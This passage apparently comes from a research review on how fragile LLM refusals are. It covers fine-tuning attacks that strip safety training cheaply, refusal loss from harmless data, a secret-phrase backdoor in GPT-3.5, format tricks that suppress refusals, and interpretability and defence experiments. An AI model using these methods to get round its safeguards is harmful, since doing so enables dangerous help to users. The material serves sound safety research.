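A model's refusals may draw on only a small part of what it can work out about right and wrong. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson identified a part of the activations that represents moral content in general. He then transplanted increasingly large portions of it between the requests in 42 matched pairs. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing as he transplanted more, but the effect on refusals stopped growing at the level produced by a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of what influenced refusals lay outside the moral part of the activations.

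Removing OLMo's refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but left its moral judgement nearly unchanged, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75. These findings may not apply widely, because refusals in Llama 3.1 8B depended on broad moral content and the result for Qwen 2.5 7B was unclear.

The format of a question can also determine whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused a substantial share of the questions when they were open-ended, but almost none when the same questions came with four possible answers and an instruction to choose a letter. Their choices were about as accurate on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on those they never refused.

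The refusal signal was weaker in the multiple-choice version. For questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the cosine similarity between its activation and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12. With answer choices, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference in Qwen was much smaller and noisier.

Epifantsev and colleagues suspected that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When they switched off ten attention heads that help Llama choose its answer, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The correct letter still had a probability of about 64%, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

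Removing the refusal direction left the models' multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged, so the direction does not seem to hold the hazardous knowledge. The knowledge also does not seem to be stored with a prohibition attached. If it were, we would expect the prohibition to apply whenever the model used that knowledge, including when it only had to choose the letter of an answer.

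## How much further training it takes to undo refusals

In 2023, further training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most of the harmful requests in a test. Researchers have since undone the refusals of larger models for a few dollars. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, though how much depends heavily on the data.

### The first measurements

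Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests, covering 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5:

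| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples weakened its refusals nearly as much as training it on a hundred. Llama needed more than ten, but 100 examples had no more effect than 50. When 100 examples of refusals were added to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose to 23.0% instead of 91.8%.

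Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a model ten times the size of the smaller Llama. Anyone could download its weights. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned version refused 5 and scored a hundredth higher on each of two tests of general ability. The work cost less than $200, including the training data, which the researchers kept private.

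The original model's refusals were already fairly easy to get round. On another set of harmful requests, a simple jailbreak prompt lowered the Llama 2 chat models' refusal rates to between 35 and 55% without any further training.

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether being the most capable model of its time made GPT-4 more resistant to losing its refusals. After training on 340 examples, it gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. The few requests the original model had answered were mostly borderline, such as one for an email promoting payday loans. The researchers put the total cost at under $245, more than half of it for writing the prompts. GPT-4 kept nearly all of its general ability, scoring 81.3% on a broad knowledge test compared with 82.0% before.

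Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder requests, and the fine-tuned model still refused six of them at first. It complied with all six after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing.

### Newer and larger models

According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours on a GPU (the kind of chip used to train models) in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The price covers only computing, so it isn't directly comparable with the $200 for Llama 2.

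The amount of further training needed has also stayed small. In a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse safeguards, and described techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature.

Developers now run such tests themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing an open-weight model should include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Further reinforcement learning brought the larger model's refusal rate close to 0%, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks.

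The researchers do not say how many training examples it took to remove the refusals. They were imitating an attacker with expert staff and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, so their result shows that further training could remove the refusals, but not how cheaply.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of the tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Without its refusals, the model would attempt dangerous tasks, but it still lacked some of the ability to do them. This conclusion dates from August 2025 and applies to one family of models.

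In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) tested six smaller open models, three of them trained to reason at length before answering. The training data contained about 100 harmful examples among some 4,900 harmless ones. The last column gives the average relative fall in score across seven tests of general ability:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Loss of general ability |
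|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 14.9% |

The training removed refusals much less cleanly than it did in 2023. Every model still refused at least a fifth of the harmful requests, and most became noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. These results don't show that newer models are harder to change, because the harmful examples made up only 2% of the data and the studies used different tests. The reasoning models lost fewer refusals, but two of them had refused less than half the requests before the training.

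Much less is known about closed models. Outsiders can fine-tune them only through the developer's service, which may screen the data. After Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about their results, the company began filtering some harmful prompts, but the original training examples still got through. Halloran cites a later experiment in which fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's refusals by as much as 95.8%. No comparable figure has turned up for the strongest closed models of 2026.

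### What counts as undone

A study can measure how often a model refuses, how harmful its answers are, or how much ability it keeps. A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. For example, if a model stops refusing but gives made-up chemistry in its answers, its refusal rate is zero but the answers may be of little use.

Halloran found that fine-tuning made all six models more compliant but less reliable. When they summarised long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points. In the Llama reasoning model, it rose from 25.3% to 91.3%.

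Halloran also removed refusals by editing the refusal direction out of the models' weights. After this edit, the same Llama model had a refusal rate of 26.2%, close to the 21.7% after fine-tuning, but only 22.7% of its summaries contained errors. So the damage to the fine-tuned model's other abilities came from that particular training, not from losing refusals.

A test of ability can also measure refusals. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it declined to answer them. After further training, it did better than human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology. Anyone who compared only the two scores would overestimate how much biology the model had learned.

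Harmfulness scores are hard to compare across studies. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest score, while Zhan and colleagues also counted answers that helped but tried to dissuade the user. On similar five-point scales, GPT-3.5 started at 1.13 in Qi and colleagues' main experiment and at 4.33 in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023). Ten harmful examples raised its score to 4.75 in the first study and 4.85 in the second. The final scores are almost the same, but training appears to have weakened refusals far more in the first study because the score rose by 3.62 points there, compared with 0.52 in the second.

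The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preparing Llama 2 7B to withstand harmful fine-tuning. A combination of two defences led to the least harmful text, but one of them alone preserved the most refusals, on five of the ten prompts. With so few prompts and only one run of each version, the results are too limited to show which defence is better.

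A fine-tuned model can also pass a safety test and still be unsafe. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they added a secret phrase.

### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of answers with the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B Chat. Two other harmless datasets had similar or smaller effects. These increases are large, but much smaller than those from fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

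*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports a much larger effect in GPT-4. OpenAI's filter blocked the harmful datasets the researchers tried, but harmless ones passed, and training on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, altered harmless examples to disrupt refusals and used them to train 16 models, including open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Safety scores fell by about 50 percentage points on average. For three of the models, the researchers also measured the effect of plain fine-tuning:

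| Model and safety test | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 94% | 88% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Sorry-Bench | 79% | 35% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B, AdvBench | 100% | 97% | 34% |
| Qwen2 7B, Sorry-Bench | 54% | 36% | 48% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama's score by 6 points on one test and 44 on the other. A researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that plain fine-tuning was fairly safe. On Sorry-Bench, plain fine-tuning even lowered Qwen2's score more than the altered examples did.

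The study included three closed models, all small, cheap versions. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had its safety score on AdvBench fall from 99.6% to 54.0%. The study trained the closed models on a full dataset rather than 1,000 examples, so these results don't show that 1,000 would have been enough.

### When the lesson carries over

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to tell a gardener how to kill every weed in a lawn. If a developer then trains the model to answer such requests, it could learn that they are harmless, or it could learn to refuse less in general.

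Wang, Hu and colleagues studied when the second of these happens in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). They altered harmless requests so that a model would tend to refuse them, paired the altered requests with the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They then tested it on harmful requests.

Training the model to stop refusing altered requests weakened its other refusals only under two conditions. First, the model had to refuse many of the altered requests before training, so that there was something to correct. Second, there had to be no easy shortcut, such as learning to ignore the end of a request when the alteration always appears there, which lets the model keep its other refusals. This shortcut doesn't work when the alteration is scattered through the request.

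The researchers tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by varying the amount of alteration and its position:

| Position of the alteration | Amount | Altered requests refused before training | Harmful requests not refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the start | Large | 100% | 17% |
| Always at the end | Large | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered | Small | 33% | 11% |
| Scattered | Medium | 43% | 32% |
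| Scattered | Large | 91% | 69% |

The second and last rows are the most informative. The model initially refused the altered requests at nearly the same rate and learned to give the same answers, but the training carried over about fourteen times as strongly when the alteration was scattered. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the difference between 5% and 69% probably isn't.

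The length of training also matters. In a smaller Llama model, changes at the end of the request weakened refusals early in training, but most refusals returned as training continued on the same data. Someone who measures refusals only once could therefore mistake a temporary drop for a lasting one.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues rewrote whole requests to avoid leaving an obvious shortcut. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the rewritten examples and scored the models' answers to three sets of harmful requests. Average harmfulness was 1.9 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 after training on ordinary harmless data and 3.2 to 4.7 after training on harmful data. An automatic safety filter flagged none of the rewritten examples.

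The researchers kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and raised the share that were rewritten from 10% to 100%. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase coming once more than 70% of the examples were rewritten. Average harmfulness rose only from 1.33 to 2.47, so although the model had almost stopped refusing, its typical answer was still well short of explicit help.

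Another experiment kept the number of training examples at 100 and used four versions of each request, which the model initially refused 6, 18, 49 and 88% of the time. After training, average harmfulness was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The answers were the same in all four versions, so the difference came from how much refusing the model had to unlearn. Training on the original requests left harmfulness at 1.00.

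This plausibly explains why harmless data varies so much in its effects. A dataset that happens to include many requests the model would refuse should weaken refusals more than one full of recipes and arithmetic. But Wang and colleagues have no way to tell in advance whether a given dataset offers a shortcut, so their theory can't yet predict which datasets are dangerous.

The change was fairly specific to harmful requests. Llama refused 3.0% of ordinary instructions before training on the rewritten examples and 3.5% after.

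### Whether undoing one prohibition loosens others

If all of a model's prohibitions share one "not", training that removes it for one kind of request should weaken the others too. There is good evidence that this happens. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single mild prompt made 15 models more permissive across many categories of harmful request. *Safety Offset Learning* reports similar spillover from training on requests that nobody had meant to prohibit.

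Training on a broad set of harmful examples is a weaker test of whether the loss of refusals spreads. If the examples already include fraud, malware and hate speech, higher compliance in all three doesn't show that training on one affected the others. Lermen and colleagues offer a more useful comparison because they left copyright out of their training data. Judging by their figures, the fine-tuned model refused about 12% of copyright questions, compared with 0.6% of questions in the categories it had trained on. Much of the change, though not all of it, had apparently spread to copyright.

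Further training often weakens refusals unevenly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, refusals consistently weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. They suggest that the original safety data may have covered some categories better than others.

Further training could undo some refusals but not others even if they all rely on a shared component. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal signal reaches 10, and the signal is 12 for questions about fraud and 20 for questions about weapons. If training weakens the shared component so that both signals fall by 5, the model will answer the questions about fraud, now at 7, but still refuse those about weapons, now at 15.

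The results with a fixed alteration are harder to explain by the removal of a shared "not". The model had refused up to 100% of the altered requests, and training taught it to answer them, yet it still refused most harmful requests. If answering had required removing the shared "not", the model should have answered the harmful requests too. Evidently, a model can learn an exception instead. The shared component may still exist, but further training does not have to act on it.

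Further training might also strengthen a general tendency to comply, which would outweigh refusals of every kind without reversing any particular prohibition.

### What a small dose can show

The evidence that refusals are fragile is strong. Small amounts of further training have undone most refusals in many open models and several closed ones, and some of those models kept nearly all their general ability. The rebound experiments on elasticity also support this.

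The small amount of further training needed also makes it unlikely that refusal training had erased the forbidden abilities. Ten examples can't teach a model to answer 330 different requests in 11 categories, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been able to write most of those answers already. This supports half of the single-negation claim, that the behaviour is still intact.

The amount of further training needed to undo refusals is very weak evidence about whether a single reversible "not" was holding the behaviour back. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying, and that the scores are 12 and 10. Training could make it comply by lowering the refusal score to 9 or by raising the compliance score to 13. Ten examples might be enough for either change, but only lowering the refusal score weakens the prohibition itself.

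A small amount of training can change other behaviours too. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona by training it on only 90 harmless-looking answers. If so few examples can teach a model something that elaborate, it is less surprising that a few can also teach it to stop refusing, however it stores its refusals.

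## What that further training changes inside the model

When training on a few harmful examples undoes a model's refusals, it usually weakens the refusal signal inside the model and strengthens the model's tendency to comply. Researchers have measured both changes directly. They have not found that the training flips the sign of a single internal "not", though few of their measurements could have detected such a flip.

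### Reversal, weakening and bypass

Further training could stop a model from refusing by reversing its refusal signal, so that harmful requests make the model less likely to refuse. It could instead weaken the signal until it no longer triggers a refusal. Or it could leave the signal unchanged and bypass it, for instance by strengthening a competing tendency to comply.

Suppose a harmful request produces a refusal signal and a compliance signal, and the model follows the larger of the two:

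| Change | Refusal signal | Compliance signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | +6 | Refuses |
| Reversal | −10 | +6 | Complies |
| Weakening | +4 | +6 | Complies |
| Bypass | +10 | +13 | Complies |

Only reversal fits the single-negation claim. Weakening and bypass can also combine. For example, the model would comply if its refusal signal were weakened to 8 and its compliance signal were 9.

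### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Lee and colleagues trained six open chat models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples. After 100 examples, the models' refusal rates on other harmful requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%.

The researchers first checked whether the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a linear classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. They then measured how often it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one; guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the figure was between 75% and 99.5%, depending on the model and layer. A classifier that used only the words of the requests reached about 84%.

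The figure never dropped below 50%, as it would have if further training had reversed the distinction and harmful requests had scored below harmless ones. However, this is weak evidence about refusal training, because base models with no safety training separated the same requests almost as well (91 to 94%, compared with 95 to 98% for their chat versions). Most of the distinction seems to come from pretraining, so it could survive even if fine-tuning removed everything that refusal training added.

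But the scores did shift, and at some layers the classifier now labelled nearly every request harmless when using the original cut-off. For example, if harmful requests used to score 8 and harmless ones 2, with a cut-off of 5, they might now score 4 and −2. Harmful requests would still score higher, but both scores would fall below the cut-off. This looks more like weakening than reversal, although the model's later layers may not use the same cut-off as the classifier.

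### Putting the original activations back

To find out where refusal could be recovered, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's whole activation with the original's throughout the prompt and the answer, then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was at most 5% when they did this at layer 12. At layer 15 it was between 77 and 91%, close to the original model's rate.

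Fine-tuning had also changed the layers after that point, but they could still turn the original activation into a refusal. Fine-tuning had evidently not removed their ability to produce refusals or made a refusal signal produce compliance.

Replacement activations from harmless prompts restored at most 10% of refusals, while those from a different harmful request restored about half in the middle layers and over 90% by layer 27. The late layers therefore seem to carry a fairly general signal to refuse.

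A whole activation contains thousands of numbers, so replacing it doesn't show which of them matter. The researchers also tried adding back only the original model's refusal direction, at several strengths and over several ranges of layers. The best version in Llama reached a refusal rate of 37%, compared with 92% for the original model. One version in Qwen 2.5 14B reached 98%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original model had refused. Adding the direction made Qwen refuse in general without restoring its ability to distinguish prompts it should refuse from those it should answer.

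In another test, the researchers let the correction vary from request to request. For each request, they took the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations. They then found the direction that accounted for most of these differences and added back only the part of each difference that lay along it.

If fine-tuning had only reversed one component at that layer, this should work perfectly. For example, reversing the first number in the activation (3, 4) gives (−3, 4), and the difference between them, (6, 0), lies along one direction. But weakening that number to give (1, 4) also leaves a difference along one direction, (2, 0). Success would therefore show that one component had changed, but not that its sign had changed.

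The table gives refusal rates after each repair:

| Model and layer | Whole activation | Largest direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lighter training, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lighter training, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
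| OLMo 2 13B, layer 17 of 40 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The OLMo results are what we would expect from a change to a single component. They are the best evidence in these experiments for the single-negation claim, though they do not establish the sign of the change. The results for the other two models differ. In the Llama model with lighter training, neither part of the difference had much effect alone, so restoring refusal apparently required both.

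The test is somewhat biased against the claim, because the direction that changes most may not be the one that matters most for refusal. At layer 26 of the more heavily trained Llama model, leaving out the largest direction still restored 68% of refusals, and leaving out a better-chosen one might have restored more. The results also come from only four training runs, with 40 requests each.

Refusal may be less likely to depend on a single component in larger models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction stopped refusals in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Arditi and colleagues, however, could switch off refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

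### Whether the refusal signal changes sign

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked a small group of refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B while the model trained on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less. Directions recomputed during training had also drifted away from the originals.

The most detailed figures are for a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights alone and learns edits to its activations instead:

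| Training checkpoint | Strength of refusal signal | Drift of the directions | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |

The strength in this table is a length, so it can't be negative. A completely reversed signal would still have a strength of 1.00, and a signal of −0.68 would look the same as one of +0.68. The final figure therefore rules out a complete reversal but not a partial one.

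The steady decline is more informative. A single signal would have to pass through zero to get from +1 to −0.68, and the strength was not near zero at any checkpoint. A signal made of several directions could reverse without vanishing, but gradual weakening is a simpler explanation.

To test whether this damage mattered, Asif and Amiri penalised changes along the refusal directions during training. Without the penalty, 41% of harmful requests succeeded, but with the strongest penalty only 7% did, the same as before training. The score on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. In the tests with ten harmful examples, the five models they protected this way still refused at least 93% of harmful requests, compared with 21 to 33% after ordinary fine-tuning.

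This suggests that the loss of refusals depends on changes to those directions. It's not conclusive, because the training method also differed from ordinary fine-tuning, and a strong penalty may make harmful behaviour harder to learn through any change to the model.

Protecting several directions during training worked much better than adding one direction back afterwards did in Lee and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the damage involves several directions, or because fine-tuning changes how later layers respond to them, which adding a direction back doesn't repair.

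*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder case of damage, in a version of Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on harmless medical text. The model still refused plain harmful requests, but an automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded 31% of the time. The researchers edited one layer's weights to amplify whatever the layer was already adding along the original model's refusal direction, and the success rate fell to 4%. This is indirect evidence that the layer's contribution still pointed toward refusal after fine-tuning.

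The signal presumably still had the right sign, because amplifying a reversed signal would have pushed the model further from refusing. Amplifying the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction helped much less, reducing the success rate only to 25%. But this model had lost little of its ability to refuse, and on one of the other attacks the edit made it slightly less safe. The results could be different for a model that has lost nearly all its refusals.

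### A stronger pull towards complying

Two small sets of training examples can have the same effect on a model's behaviour but different effects inside it. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on two sets of ten examples. One set contained harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other changed how the model described itself. Both sets raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

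After the model was trained on the harmful answers, its activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests in the middle layers, but much less clearly after about layer 19. After it was trained on the new identity, the activations differed about as clearly as the original model's did at every layer. The identity training had shifted the activations in a direction unrelated to harmfulness.

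The researchers also measured how training changed the scores of possible first words in an answer:

| Change in score | Harmful answers | New identity |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Average of the words that lost | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average of the words that gained | +4.1 | +3.9 |

Most of the words whose scores fell, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", tend to begin refusals, and many of those whose scores rose, such as "Here", tend to begin helpful answers. With the harmful answers, the gap between a typical refusal word and a typical compliance word moved by about 11 points, and nearly two-thirds of that came from weaker refusal words. With the new identity, only half of the movement came from weaker refusal words. These proportions are rough because the averages include only words whose scores changed by more than one point. Still, weakening and bypass both seem to have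 contributed in each case.

Much of the change came from the model's last layer, which raised the scores for compliance words far more than it lowered the scores for refusal words. Leong and colleagues conclude that this boost overwhelmed the refusal signal from earlier layers. If both kinds of training had worked by reversing the same "not", their effects inside the model should have been much more alike.

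Training on harmless data provides the clearest case of bypass. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmless examples, after which as many as 85.7% of harmful requests succeeded. They converted the activation at each layer into word scores to see how a model arrived at its first word. Before this training, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. Afterward, refusal words still gained through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended with higher scores.

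In the terms of the first table, the refusal signal was still positive, but the compliance signal was now larger. Word scores from the middle of a model only approximately show what it is computing, so the researchers also swapped activations between the models before and after the harmless training. The final layer had the greatest influence on whether the model refused, but this is not very informative because the activation there almost completely determines the next word.

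If the refusal signal survives, a small correction should restore refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a few safety examples restored them, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without any training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example restored refusals to their earlier level, even after fine-tuning on large amounts of harmful data.

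So refusals can be as easy to restore as they are to remove. Training might be switching a single "not" on and off, or refusing and complying might be so closely matched that a small change could tip the model either way. Both explanations fit this result equally well.

### The first few words

A small change at the start of an answer can have a large effect on the rest. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of finishing one it has started. It will give the full answer 0.9% of the time. If further training raises the chance of starting to 90% and changes nothing else, the model will give the full answer 81% of the time.

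Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a reply. They compared chat models' predictions on harmful answers with those of the base versions and found the largest differences over the first few tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

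Even a base model became mostly safe when its answer began with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from ordinary text that people who refuse to do something rarely go on to do it. To make it safe, refusal training would only need to teach it to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

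Further training on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the same opening tokens. After six updates to its weights, Llama 2 7B Chat's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers limited changes to its predictions strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for later ones, the share reached 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. In a Gemma model, the share was 1.9% with these limits and 81.6% without them.

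This partly supports the single-negation claim, because most of the harmful answer is intact and a small learned change, a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense, keeps the model from starting it. But Qi and colleagues identified where in the answer the change acts, and many components of the model could affect the words it writes there. Preferring to start with "I cannot" is also different from negating the harmful answer.

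Harmful fine-tuning must change more than the first few words of a model's answers. When Leong and colleagues started their fine-tuned models' answers with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without it. Qi and colleagues' base model, which had never had safety training, was much better at continuing a refusal safely. The studies used different requests and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the harmful training did more than remove a safety layer. Removing only that layer should have left a model at least as likely to complete a refusal as the base model was.

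Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusals less dependent on the first few words by training Llama 2 7B Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model went on to give harmful content 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. The new model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, though in several cases less so than the original.

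### Freezing the layers that matter

If further training can undo refusals only by changing one particular component, freezing that component should preserve them. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this idea by freezing every layer up to the depth at which the original activations had restored refusal, which in Llama 3.1 8B meant the first 18 of 32 layers. They then repeated the training on 100 harmful examples, changing only the remaining layers.

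The refusal rate still fell to 4% or less in all six models. When the researchers again put the original activations back into Llama, refusal returned only at about layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15, so the training had disrupted refusal in a different part of the model.

With less training, it mattered more which layers were frozen. After five harmful examples, Llama refused 91 to 96% of harmful requests if the researchers had frozen those 18 layers, and at most 5% if they had frozen nothing. When they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model, it refused only 16 to 24%. Training on very few examples therefore does seem to act mainly on one region, as the single-negation claim predicts, but by 25 examples, freezing that region gave little or no protection.

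The models also differed in which layers were vulnerable. Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal rates to 32% or less in all six models. Training only the last layer reduced them to 13% or less in four models, but the two OLMo models still refused at least 66% of harmful requests.

Some of the loss was in the standard wording of refusals. With the layers frozen, 30% of the models' answers to harmful requests contained no standard refusal but were still safe, compared with 7% without freezing. When asked for a program to steal company data, for example, Llama repeated the request and added that this would be illegal and unethical.

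These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the prohibition is stored in a fixed set of layers, which training must change to restore the behaviour. The prohibition could still depend on a single direction in the model's activations, because freezing a layer protects its weights but doesn't stop later layers from altering or outweighing its output. In the original models, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone was enough to stop refusals, so even the last layer can interfere with it.

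If training mainly targeted the refusal direction, however, the changes to the weights should be concentrated along it. Lee and colleagues found that they were only 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along that direction as along a random one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction accounts for very little of the change, so the refusal direction also accounts for only a small part of it.

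### Undoing the largest part of the weight change

One repair worked well enough to suggest that a few components do most of the damage. Lee and colleagues had used a common form of fine-tuning that limits the change to each weight matrix (a table of weights) to a sum of 16 simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

Each pattern adds a direction u to the output in proportion to how much of a direction v is in the input. The numbers σ are the sizes of the patterns, ordered from largest to smallest.

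When the researchers removed the two largest patterns from each matrix, refusal rates returned to between 76 and 100% in four models, across three training runs and up to five doses each. Removing two random patterns never raised the rate above 26%. In three of the models, removing only the largest pattern brought the rate back to at least 88%. The repaired models also refused very few harmless requests, so they could again distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the refusal direction to Qwen had not restored this ability.

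This is weaker evidence than it may seem that a small, removable change had disabled refusal. The repair removed two patterns per matrix, and Llama has four of the trained matrices in each of its 32 layers, so it removed 256 patterns in total. In Llama, the two largest patterns per matrix made up more than two-thirds of the total change after 100 examples, measured by squared size. Undoing most of the change to a model would probably undo most of its effect, even if no single component were responsible. The random patterns were a weak comparison because they were usually much smaller.

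The four models had also trained for only three passes through the data, with changes confined to the parts that control attention. When the researchers trained more of Llama's weights and varied the number of passes, the repair became less effective:

| Passes through the data | Share of the change in the two largest patterns | Refusal rate after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 79% |
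| 3 | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 60% | 41% |
| 8 | 61% | 34% |

As training continued, the two largest patterns made up a growing share of the change, yet removing them restored fewer and fewer refusals, probably because the whole change was also growing. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, the part that remained after removing them was about three times as large after eight passes as after one. With enough training, the smaller patterns could apparently stop most refusals on their own.

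The researchers also trained a version of Llama to withstand this repair. Removing the two largest patterns from each of its matrices restored no refusals.

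## Relearning a forbidden behaviour compared with learning it for the first time

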